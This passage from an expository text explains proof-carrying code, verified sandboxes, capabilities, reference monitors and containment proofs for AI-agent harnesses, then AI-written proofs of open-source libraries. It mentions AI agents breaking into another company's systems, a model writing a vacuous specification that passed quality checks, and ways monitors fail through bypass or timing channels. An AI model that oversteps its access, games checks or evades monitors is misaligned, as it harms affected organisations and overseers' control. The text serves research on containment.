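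1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains a program that computes verification conditions, a set of proof rules, and a precondition that describes how the recipient will call the code. If wr(a) means that the code may write to address a, the precondition for the buffer includes wr(buf + j) for every j from 0 to 63.
2. The author compiles the routine to machine code, computes the verification condition and proves it. The author then sends the machine code, the loop invariant and the proof.
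3. The recipient computes the verification condition again, from the machine code that arrived. This step is essential, because a dishonest author could otherwise send a valid proof about some other program.
4. The recipient checks that the proof follows the published rules and that it proves this particular formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks on memory accesses.

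The generator for machine code uses the rules already described. An addition becomes a substitution, a conditional jump becomes a branch, and a store to address a adds the condition wr(a). Each loop must come with an invariant, and the generator requires each invariant to imply the verification condition of the code that follows it. Because the proof is about machine code, the recipient doesn't need to trust the author's compiler and may even accept hand-written assembly.

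Checking a proof is much simpler than searching for one. Necula and Lee wrote predicates and proofs in a formal language called LF, in which a proof is valid if its types match, so the proof checker is a type checker. Their checker took about five pages of C. Necula proved the scheme sound for his case study. This means that if the verification condition is provable and the recipient calls the code as promised, the program reads only memory that the policy allows, and the postcondition holds if the program ends.

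Policies can also do more than keep memory accesses inside a block. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, each entry in a kernel table has a tag and a data word. The user's code may read both words of its own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Their sample program loads the data and adds one to it before testing the tag, because that order is faster on the processor. It writes the result back only after testing the tag, so it satisfies the policy, and the checker confirmed this in 1.4 milliseconds. Necula and Lee note that the types in Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs are distributed, couldn't express this policy.

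### What happens if someone alters the code or the certificate

Suppose an attacker intercepts the repaired routine and its certificate, and changes the check from n ≤ 64 to n ≤ 65. The recipient computes the verification condition from the altered code, so its entry condition now requires n ≤ 65 to imply n ≤ 64. That is false when n = 65, so the old proof doesn't match this formula and no other proof exists. If the attacker also weakens the invariant to n ≤ 65, the entry condition becomes true, but the step condition fails at i = 64 and n = 65.

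Altering only the certificate doesn't help the attacker either. If a step no longer follows from earlier ones, or the proof now proves a different formula, the recipient rejects the package. If the altered certificate is another valid proof of the right formula, the code is still safe.

Some changes cause safe code to be rejected. If somebody changes the check to n ≤ 32, the routine is still safe, but the old certificate proves a slightly different formula, so the routine needs a new proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* accepts the same kind of error in its own checkers, which may reject a correct certificate. A usable result is then lost, but no wrong result is accepted because of the error.

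Other alterations pass the check. If the attacker makes the routine add 1 to each byte before writing it, the write positions stay the same, so the verification condition does too, and the original certificate still passes. The buffer now contains the wrong data. Necula and Lee call their binaries "completely tamper-proof" because the recipient either detects an alteration or can run the altered code without harm, where harm means violating the published policy. A policy about memory doesn't cover the contents of the buffer, so a recipient who cares about them needs a stronger postcondition.

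A digital signature can show that code came from a particular author and that nobody changed it on the way, but the author can still sign an unsafe program. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on the author. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) relies on this to reject misleading output from its own proof-writing agent.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and decide which network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also banned backward jumps, which guaranteed that every filter would finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for a DEC Alpha workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

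| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The kernel checks a packet filter's proof once, when it loads the filter. Necula and Lee ran their proof-carrying filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at their university. The usual solution at the time, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, and it was about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25 per cent faster than filters with inserted run-time checks, a technique called software fault isolation. According to Necula, they ran twice as fast as filters written in the safe subset of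 the language Modula-3. Modula-3's types couldn't express that every packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler kept bounds checks that the proofs made unnecessary.

The filter for TCP packets ran fast enough to make up for its checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. That network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so even 28,000 packets would take less than half a minute to arrive.

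The comparison with fault isolation is slightly inexact because the fault-isolated filters followed a weaker policy, which let them access the whole 2,048-byte segment around a packet. The choice of programs is a bigger limitation, since four short filters without loops are about the easiest one could choose. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they describe as "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds per filter and sometimes could not continue until a programmer gave it another fact about arithmetic.

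They also tried one program with a loop, a checksum routine of 39 instructions. The routine and its proof together took up 1,610 bytes. Checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's C version. But they had to write the loop invariants by hand, which they named as the main obstacle to automating the proofs. Proofs can also become exponentially long when a program has many branches in a row, although this didn't happen in their examples. Placing extra invariants between the branches splits the formula to be proved into smaller parts.

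An author who can't find a proof can change the program instead. If it isn't clear that i stays below 64, the author can insert a test just before the write, which makes the proof easy. The test takes time whenever it runs, so in the worst case proof-carrying code becomes something like software fault isolation.

### Proof-carrying code from language models

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, proposed the same arrangement for code completions, the code that a language model suggests to a programmer. The model's provider finds the proof using large computers, and the user checks it on a small one. The user then doesn't need to trust the model or the company that runs it.

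Most users can't write formal specifications, so Kamran and colleagues have them pick a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains the pattern `..`", which they can reuse for any number of tasks. All operations with outside effects must go through a fixed set of functions, called the effectful interface. A generator turns the chosen property into preconditions on the dangerous functions in this interface. In the buffer example, the function that writes a byte would have the precondition 0 ≤ i < 64. The model must then write code in which the verifier can prove the precondition at every call. The verifier can check each call separately, which is useful because a completion is often only part of a program. If a proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

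The prototype uses Dafny, covers seven file operations and allows up to five attempts. The generator exists only in the design. In the prototype, the researchers translated safety properties into preconditions by hand, though they say automating the translation would have been straightforward in their case study.

The case study's single task is to write a function that adds a given file name to the directory `/home/user/documents/`. In August 2024, the researchers gave it to GPT-4 in Python, with no safety property. The model returned a function that only joins the directory and the file name. Given the name `../../../etc/passwd`, the function returns a path that leads out of the directory to a sensitive system file. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the task in Dafny, with five worked examples and a joining function that had eleven preconditions. The first attempt passed the verifier. It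 used about 3,350 tokens, and a query cost roughly 11 cents.

Kamran and colleagues write that the Dafny code "provably avoids" the weakness, but the proof depends on the caller. One precondition of GPT-4's function is that the file name contains no dangerous pattern. The function doesn't test this itself, and its body joins the two parts much as the Python version does. Similarly, we could replace the buffer check with "requires n ≤ 64" above the original loop. That version verifies, and it is safe if all its callers are verified too. But if unverified code calls it with a number straight from the network, the buffer can overflow again. To protect the file code from unverified callers, some verified function has to accept any name and test it at run time.

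The comparison with Python is also uneven, because only the Dafny prompt mentioned safety. So we can't tell from the study whether the proof requirement itself made GPT-4 write better code. The study does show that a 2023 model could satisfy a machine-checked safety policy on one small task.

### Later systems

Newer work with language models often aims at full correctness. In *P$^{3}$* (2026), every program the system accepts comes with a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that it meets a formal specification. Such a proof covers more than a general safety property, but each task needs its own specification, and users who write their own are responsible for making sure it is adequate.

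*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certifying each of an agent's actions rather than its program. The recipient sets a policy, and the agent sends each proposed action with a short cryptographic proof that the action complies. The recipient can check the proof without repeating the agent's computation, and the agent can keep some of its data private. This works for any agent, even one whose code nobody could verify. However, each certificate covers only one action, whereas a proof about the copying routine covers every packet in advance.

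The closest descendants of the 1996 experiment are in Linux, where eBPF succeeded the BPF filters that Necula and Lee compared their method with. *VEP* (2025) stays close to the original scheme. The programmer annotates a C program, a verifier checks it outside the kernel, and a compiler carries the annotations over to the bytecode, where a small proof checker examines them.

Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a hybrid called BCF to the kernel's developers. The kernel keeps its interval analysis, which accepts many programs without any proof. When the analysis can't establish a safety condition $C$ on a path with condition $P$, the kernel constructs the formula $P \wedge \neg C$, which describes a run that takes this path and violates $C$. A solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. If it succeeds, it returns the proof for the kernel to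 check.

Cai and colleagues trace this for the 800-byte buffer. The path condition is 0 ≤ u ≤ 800, and the violation is that the second record ends after byte 800. The certificate takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The important step cancels u against −u in u + (800 − u), which shows that the limit is exactly 800. A violation would then require 800 < 800, which is impossible, so the kernel can accept the program it had rejected.

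This method verified 403 of 512 previously rejected programs, or 79 per cent, according to a result of Sun's that Starovoitov (2025) quotes in *Re*, a reply on the kernel mailing list. In a related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler produces the certificates in advance, so that the kernel doesn't have to wait for a solver while it loads a program. Both projects put a proof checker inside the kernel, where a bug could let in an attacker's program. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker and wrote a formally verified replacement.

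## How can code be kept from opening connections it has no permission for?

"No unauthorised network connection" is a safety property, so both proofs and monitors can enforce it. Enforcing it is a practical need, because in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. OpenAI describes the event in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

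Suppose an AI system writes a program that adds up a company's salaries and sends the total to the payroll server. The allow-list $A$ has one entry, the host payroll.example on port 443.

    host  := read("settings.txt")
    total := sum(read("salaries.txt"))
    text  := format(total)
    c     := connect(host, 443)
    send(c, text)

The function `format` comes from a library that nobody has verified. The program could break the policy if the settings file names a different host or if `format` opens a connection of its own.

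### Proving the policy of the source code

The method from the previous section deals with the settings file. Give `connect(h, q)` the precondition $(h, q) \in A$. Working backwards from the call, the verifier finds that $(\mathit{host}, 443) \in A$ must hold for everything the settings file could contain. That is false, and the solver can return a counterexample such as host = "other.example". The repair is a test before the call:

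    if host = "payroll.example" then
        c := connect(host, 443)
        send(c, text)

The condition to prove is now that if the host is payroll.example, the host with port 443 is on the list. This condition is true. At run time, the only check on the connection is this test in the program.

The library is harder to verify, because proving the policy for the whole program requires showing that `format` opens no connections, and for an unverified library this is only an assumption. Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues (2023) point out in *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** that the compilers for proof languages such as Dafny and F\* rely on such assumptions without checking them, so the guarantee can fail once someone links the verified program with other code.

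Andrici and colleagues' framework, SCIO\*, turns the assumptions into run-time checks. The unverified code gets a special input-output library, in which a monitor checks each operation against a record of past events before it runs. A check after `format` returns would be too late, because the salaries could already be on the network. The verified part of the program needs no such checks on its own operations. They have a machine-checked proof that a verified program keeps its overall policy when linked with any unverified code of this kind, and they tried the framework on a small web server linked with hostile request handlers. However, the theorem requires the unverified code to be written in a subset of F\*, with input and output as its only side effects, so it does not cover an ordinary C library that calls the operating system directly.

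### Requiring a token for every network call

A **capability** is an unforgeable token that a program must hold to perform a given operation. If `connect` requires a capability that `format` never receives, `format` can't connect, even if its author intended it to. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among areas of AI security, well above formal verification.

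*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT, in which an AI agent acts by submitting short Scala 3 programs. A function called `requestNetwork` takes a list of hosts and a block of code, and gives the block a token for those hosts. The compiler records in each value's type which tokens the value can use. A function of type `Int -> String` can use none, so if the payroll program accepts `format` only with this type, the compiler rejects any version of `format` that opens a connection. The token also can't leave the block. If the block returned a function that uses the token, the function's type would have to include a token that doesn't exist outside the block, so the program wouldn't compile.

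This works only if code can't forge a token or hide one from the type checker. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in a "safe mode" that bans unchecked type casts and reflection (a feature that lets a program inspect and call its own parts by name). The type checker determines which code may use the network at all, and the library checks the actual host against the list at run time. Someone other than the program's author must control that list, because a program that could give itself access to any host would be unrestricted.

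The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, whose capability checking is still experimental, and on the runtime and a library of about 1,000 lines. Programmers can mark a library module as "assumed safe", which exempts it from the checks, so a wrong mark could let a network call through. If the agent is allowed to start external commands, Scala's type system can't check what those commands do, and the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands.

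Writing programs this way did little harm to the agents' performance. In simulated customer service, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent.

### Confining the compiled code

A sandbox does not require a particular source language, so it can hold both the program and its library. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, uses software fault isolation, the technique that Necula and Lee's packet filters competed with. A WebAssembly program refers to its memory by 32-bit positions, counted from the start of a range that the host reserves for it. *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023) explains that the host can reserve a range large enough that every bad position lands in an unused part and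 causes a fault, which the host can handle. The paper also notes that a WebAssembly program can perform no input or output by default.

The payroll program therefore needs its host to supply a function for connecting. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes WASI, the standard set of such functions, which follows the capability model, so a program can reach only the resources its host grants. For this program, the host could supply `connect_payroll()`, which takes no arguments, so neither the program nor `format` could specify another destination.

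The sandbox is the part that needs proof. In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues write that the memory checks in compiled WebAssembly can now be verified, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. Those results cover only code inside the sandbox, so WaVe verifies the runtime, the host software that carries out requests for files and connections. According to the slides for *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, building one formally verified sandboxing compiler took about two person-years.

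*Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) nevertheless calls the verification of WebAssembly compilers an open question. The claims are compatible if the open question is whether a compiler translates programs correctly. Confinement is a weaker requirement, since a compiler could translate `sum` incorrectly and still confine the resulting code to its sandbox.

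The sandbox itself has no allow-list. If the host supplies a general `connect(h, q)` that doesn't check its arguments, the program can reach any server without accessing memory outside its own.

### Sending every request through a gate

A **reference monitor** is a piece of trusted code that approves or refuses every operation of a given kind. For the payroll program, it would have the only access to the network and would compare each requested destination with $A$. The program itself could be arbitrary machine code, because the proof would only need to show that the monitor decides correctly and that no request can bypass it.

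A kernel that isolates programs can provide the second guarantee. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that does little more than separate programs and pass messages between them. Its developers proved that its C code behaves only as an abstract specification allows, and later work extended the proofs to cover information flow. This took roughly 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. On seL4, the payroll program, the monitor and the network driver would run as three components, with one channel from the program to the monitor and one from the monitor to the driver.

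A mistake in the configuration, such as a forgotten channel from the program to the driver, would defeat this arrangement even though every theorem about the kernel would still be true. The driver is another weak point because it is usually unverified and controls a device that may be able to write to memory directly.

| Mechanism | Established in advance | Checked at run time | What would break it |
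|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the source | Every connection in the verified code is on the list | Only the program's own tests | An unverified library that connects |
| Capabilities | Code without the token makes no network call | The host, against the list | A forged token, an external command, a faulty library |
| Verified sandbox | Compiled code stays in its memory and uses only the host's functions | Memory bounds, and whatever the host's functions check | A host function that is wrong or too general |
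| Monitor on an isolating kernel | The monitor decides correctly and nothing bypasses it | Every request | An extra channel, an unverified driver |

### Containment Verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify a monitor for AI agents. The monitor is in the **harness**, the ordinary software around an AI model that turns its outputs into actions. Their proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type `Action`. The verifier, Dafny, must then show that the harness follows the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training, intelligence or intentions, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the guarantee "independent of alignment".

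In their formalism, a policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on the state before a step, the model's action, the resulting event and the state afterwards. For the payroll example, the condition requires every connect event to name an entry in $A$. If the model proposes a connection to another host, the harness refuses it and the resulting event has no outside effect, so the condition holds.

The theorem relates a simple abstract model $M$ of the harness to a detailed model $I$. It has two assumptions:

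- In $M$, every step satisfies the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses.
- $I$ refines $M$. Their initial states match, and every step of $I$ has a matching step of $M$ with the same action. If the step of $M$ satisfies the policy, so does the matching step of $I$.

Every run of $I$ satisfies the policy, because we can build a matching run of $M$ one step at a time from the same actions. Each step of $M$ satisfies the policy, so the matching step of $I$ does too.

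To apply this to a real system, Moon and Varshney must also assume that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the harness and appears in the model as an event. They call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is the same no-bypass condition that seL4 can help to enforce, and the guarantee depends mostly on it. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the proof can establish which commands reach the shell but not what they do there.

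Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines with four kinds of action. They proved that it reads files only under one directory, calls only listed tools and stops after a set number of steps. They named network connections as a target but didn't verify a policy for them. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two test agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through an agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

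One of these proofs put no limit on which documents an agent could read, even though reading a document was the agent's sensitive operation. The specification template had fields only for file paths and tool calls, and when the model writing the specification could see the agent's source code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The statement "every tool call is on the allowed list" was then true in every run, because there were no tool calls to check. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks. When the model couldn't see the source code, it treated document reads as tool calls, and the proof did restrict them.

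Moon and Varshney rate their own guarantee as "universal" and sandboxing as "empirical". That rating is fair for sandboxes such as Docker, which have no proof, but not for WaVe, which has one. Moon and Varshney also acknowledge that both approaches are needed, since a sandbox can block the effects that bypass the harness.

### Access control as a parsing problem

Even a short monitor can misread a request. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, September 2026) presents a design that starts from four published flaws in firewall products. In each case, the enforcement code departed from the intended policy, for example because two components interpreted the same web address differently.

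Their gate turns each decision into a question about the format of a 75-byte block. The block contains the user's role, permissions and recent request count, eight rules, and the request. EverParse, a tool that generates verified parsers, produces C code that accepts the block only if the request is authorised. A rule $r_i$ has a path $p_i$, a set of methods $m_i$ (such as reading or writing), a minimum role $\rho_i$ and a set of required permissions $\sigma_i$. It matches if

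$$f(q, s, r_i) = (p = p_i) \wedge (m \subseteq m_i) \wedge (\alpha \ge \rho_i) \wedge (\sigma_i \subseteq \sigma)$$

where $p$ and $m$ come from the request $q$, and the role $\alpha$ and permissions $\sigma$ come from the user's session $s$. The request is authorised if at least one rule matches and the updated request count $c'$ is below a limit:

$$D(\pi, q, s) = (c' < N) \wedge \bigvee_{i=1}^{8} f(q, s, r_i)$$

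Suppose the path `/api/policy` has only two rules, one that lets administrators read and write and one that lets operators read. An operator's write request doesn't match the role in the first rule or the method in the second, so the gate refuses it. Unused rule slots contain a reserved path number that no request can have, so a gate with no rules refuses every request.

The main theorem states that the C code $V$, applied to the encoded block $E$, accepts exactly the authorised requests:

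$$V(E(\pi, q, s)) = \text{true} \iff D(\pi, q, s)$$

This holds for every policy $\pi$ in the language, every request and every session, so an administrator can edit the rules without a new proof as long as the set of paths stays the same. The proof has two parts. The F\* type checker and Z3 establish that the C code implements the format specification, and a short proof on paper shows that the specification matches $D$.

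Iammongkol and colleagues list nine assumptions. Six concern the theorem: the reserved number is never a real path, the hand-written code that copies bytes into the block is correct, the proof tools are sound, the C compiler is correct, the processor stores numbers in the expected byte order, and the permissions are independent of one another. The byte-copying code is the only unverified piece in the core of the design, and a wrong position in that code would silently corrupt the block. The other three assumptions concern the seL4 kernel, which ensures that requests reach the gate. They are that its specification captures the intended property, that the hardware works, and that the unverified boot code and drivers work correctly. The seL4 version they deployed is not the fully verified configuration, so their system doesn't have the kernel's full guarantee.

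A decision with eight rules took at most 17 nanoseconds. Checking the proof took 19 seconds for eight rules and 252 seconds for 24, but with 32 rules Z3 ran out of memory at about 24 gigabytes. With 512 rules split into 64 separately verified groups, checking took about 17 minutes in total, and each decision took less than a microsecond. This was enough to cover all 420 paths in the access rules of the OPNsense firewall, but the complete deployment used only eight rules, and its end-to-end test had seven cases.

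The gate checks incoming web requests, whereas the payroll policy covers outgoing connections. The researchers expect the method to work for any request-and-response protocol whose security-relevant fields have fixed positions. The gate could check a destination instead of a path, and the payroll policy would then need only one rule.

### Checking effects instead of code

In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (September 2026), Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler consider systems code that an AI repeatedly rewrites to suit new hardware or workloads. Because each rewrite would need a new proof, they instead let the generated code propose effects and allow only a fixed, hand-written mediator to carry them out.

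Their example is a disk driver. The operating system asks it to write eight blocks of data starting at block 100, but the driver proposes to write them starting at block 200. The data come from the right place in memory and block 200 is a legal address, so a permission check alone would allow the write. The mediator compares the proposal with the original request and rejects it before anything reaches the disk, because the block numbers differ. The driver must also attach a single-use token to each proposal, which prevents it from carrying out one request twice.

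The intended guarantee is **committed-trace safety**, which means that at any moment, the sequence of effects carried out so far is the beginning of a sequence the specification allows. Hu and colleagues make this conditional on several assumptions: the specification and interpreter are correct, nothing can bypass the mediator, the code that performs the effects is trusted, effects happen one at a time, every possible outcome of each effect is listed, and crashes follow a stated model. The guarantee doesn't cover timing or errors in the specification, and it doesn't ensure that the driver does anything.

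They also give six conditions under which mediation is possible. Three concern the information available to the mediator: which operation an effect belongs to, every input the specification needs, and which effects go together and in what order. A disk command meets these conditions because it names its operation, but a raw write to a directory block doesn't, since the same bytes could create a folder, delete one or corrupt the disk. The other three are engineering requirements: nothing bypasses the mediator, every outcome is on a known list, and saving data permanently is an explicit command. By the same reasoning, a network mediator is in the wrong place if it receives only encrypted packets, because it can't determine what the program is sending.

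This is a position paper with no proof, implementation or measurements, so committed-trace safety is still an unproven goal. Hu and colleagues object that a hostile generator need not supply a proof. This objection is weak, because under proof-carrying code the recipient would refuse to run a program that came without one, and so would lose the use of the program but stay safe. Their stronger objection is that a proof about a driver relies on a model of the hardware, which is never complete. A mediator also relies on assumptions about hardware, but fewer, because it needs only a list of possible outcomes and not an explanation of why they occur.

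### What a correct allow-list still lets through

Even if every connection the payroll program opens provably goes to payroll.example on port 443, the salaries can still leak in at least three ways.

**The allowed host may pass data on.** The policy doesn't limit what the program sends to the payroll server, which might forward it by email or show it on a public page. One answer is to verify the server as well, but its owner may not allow that. The other is to prove noninterference, which means that secret data doesn't affect what the program sends.

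TACIT can enforce a version of this. It wraps secret files in a type called `Classified`, and a program may apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no capabilities. The result stays wrapped. In 131 trials per model, which included planted instructions and direct requests for secrets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 leaked no secrets with the wrapper. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11.

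The total is also computed from secrets, so it stays wrapped, and the payroll program can't do its job unless someone authorises an exception for the sum. Even this narrow exception reveals an individual's salary if a department has only one employee. The protection can also make the system less useful. Odersky and colleagues report that TACIT completed 52.9 per cent of simulated office tasks with the model o4-mini-high, against a published 81.4 per cent for CaMeL, a system that tracks secrets at run time. TACIT did better in some other settings.

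Hu and colleagues' mediator would instead compare the outgoing message with the one the specification requires. For the payroll program, it would have to add up the salaries itself, which would make the generated program unnecessary. This approach makes sense only where checking an effect is much easier than producing it.

**Looking up a name sends data.** In Moon and Varshney's terms, a lookup that the model doesn't record as an event violates effect exclusivity. The stronger property requires every event that sends anything, including a lookup, to be on the list. A simple way to achieve this is to store the server's address in the monitor and let the program refer to it only as "entry 1", but someone must then update the monitor whenever the address changes.

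Lookups can also return a wrong address, so that an event labelled "payroll.example" leads to a different machine. To rule this out, the policy must require the remote machine to prove its identity cryptographically. The code that checks the identity then needs its own proof or becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the organisations that issue the credentials become part of that base too.

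**The timing of a message can carry information.** Suppose the program sends one correct total per hour but chooses the second when it sends it. An observer who can distinguish the 3,600 possible seconds learns up to $\log_2 3600 \approx 11.8$ bits from each message, so 22 messages can convey a 256-bit encryption key. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantee, as do Hu and colleagues.

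To rule this out, noninterference must treat the time of each message as a public output. The usual method is to send messages on a fixed schedule. Here, a separate component would send one message of constant length every hour, even when there is nothing to report. The send time then reveals nothing about the salaries, provided that the component keeps to its schedule whatever the program does. This delays reports by up to an hour and produces regular messages that may be empty. The delay is tolerable for a payroll report, but it would make an agent that needs hundreds of quick exchanges with a server very slow.

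## Can AI systems write the proofs?

For most software, writing the proofs has taken too much work. The seL4 kernel needed 48 lines of proof for each line of code, and the first version of its proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools. More automatic tools reduce the labour but don't remove it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying Amazon's authorization engine in Dafny took four person-years of expert work. It also shows a 16-line C function that appends a value to a linked list and needs 34 lines of annotations before VeriFast accepts it.

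Almost all of this effort goes into finding the proofs, and language models can now do much of it.

### Propose, check, revise

Most systems run the model in a loop:

1. The model receives a specification, with or without existing code.
2. It proposes whatever is missing, such as a program, loop invariants or a complete proof.
3. The verifier accepts the proposal or returns errors.
4. The model revises its proposal with the errors in view, and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts or the budget runs out.

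For the repaired copying routine, a model might first propose the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, which is too weak. After the solver returns a counterexample, the model adds n ≤ 64, and the second attempt passes. If the model rewrote the loop instead, it would waste time, but the verifier still wouldn't accept an unsafe routine.

This matters more in a loop than for a single attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

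$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p = 0.05 and K = 50, this is 92 per cent, so a model that is usually wrong can still be useful. Now replace the verifier with a test suite that wrongly passes one bad program in 100. By the same formula, the chance that at least one of 50 bad programs passes is about 40 per cent, and it grows with every further attempt. With a sound verifier it stays at zero. (Real attempts aren't independent, because the model sees its earlier errors and because some problems defeat it every time.)

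A proof can also be trusted when it is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day.

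Metz reports that training AI systems to verify code is significantly harder than training them on mathematics, because software is messier and its rules are less settled. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert's account from the verification company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole job.

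### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem published a much larger project. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs (fuzzing). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

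The project avoided the need to write specifications from scratch by starting from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, for example to an image decoder. The fuzzer runs it on many strings and watches for crashes. The test therefore already contains most of a specification, because it fixes how to call the library and what counts as failure. The only thing left to change is the set of inputs, from the strings that the fuzzer happened to try to all strings up to some length. For a test program $p$, the statement to prove is roughly

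$$\forall x:\ |x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; p(x)\ \text{exits normally}$$

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write into the code. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ input strings of the length considered, so fuzzing could never test them all. Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test entry points exit normally on all such inputs, and Rocq checked the proofs.

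The proofs are about instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, rather than the source code. As in Necula and Lee's scheme, nobody has to trust the compiler, and nobody has to rewrite the library in a language built for verification. But the proofs are long. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so these proofs are much longer than seL4's for the same amount of source code. Paying people to write them would be ruinously expensive, but a model can write them using machine time.

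A false statement has no proof, so Claude found bugs when it tried to prove that they didn't exist. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used XML parser libexpat. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, lists several others. In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted range. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers favour short inputs because they run faster, so they would be slow to find a bug like this. Claude also fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

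"Exits normally" is a weak property, since a decompressor can satisfy it while returning the wrong data. Claude proved stronger properties in two other parts of the project. It proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and used the verifier Verus to prove that the interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the standard implementation. CPython has no official formal definition, so the researchers also had to check whether the formal description matched the real program. They compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining disagreements, up to about 850, as known edge cases.

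The crash proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs in a modelled Linux environment. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover bugs that occur when two parts of a program change the same memory at once. A statically linked program has all its code in one file and does not load libraries later. Most laptops and phones use other kinds of processor, and the same library compiled for them would need its own proof. The proofs also do not cover functions that no fuzz test reaches, or larger inputs.

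Anthropic is reporting on its own model here, and its partner sells the same kind of work. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* quotes the partner as saying that AI now writes all of its proofs. Anyone who has the files can check the proofs with Rocq, so their correctness is less in doubt than how far the result generalises. The figure of 123 libraries counts only successes, so it doesn't show how likely the method is to work on another library.

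Cost is also hard to judge. РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to make verification substantially cheaper, which suggests that it is still expensive at this scale. Inc. Russia reports that, in a smaller project, a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had previously taken three people five months. However, one successful project is weak evidence of what verification costs on average, and the researcher has since joined a start-up that sells it.

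### A study in which most attempts failed

In June 2026, Fan and colleagues reported results that look much worse. They asked models to supply the missing annotations for 303 C functions, and only 31.4 per cent of the outputs passed the verifier.

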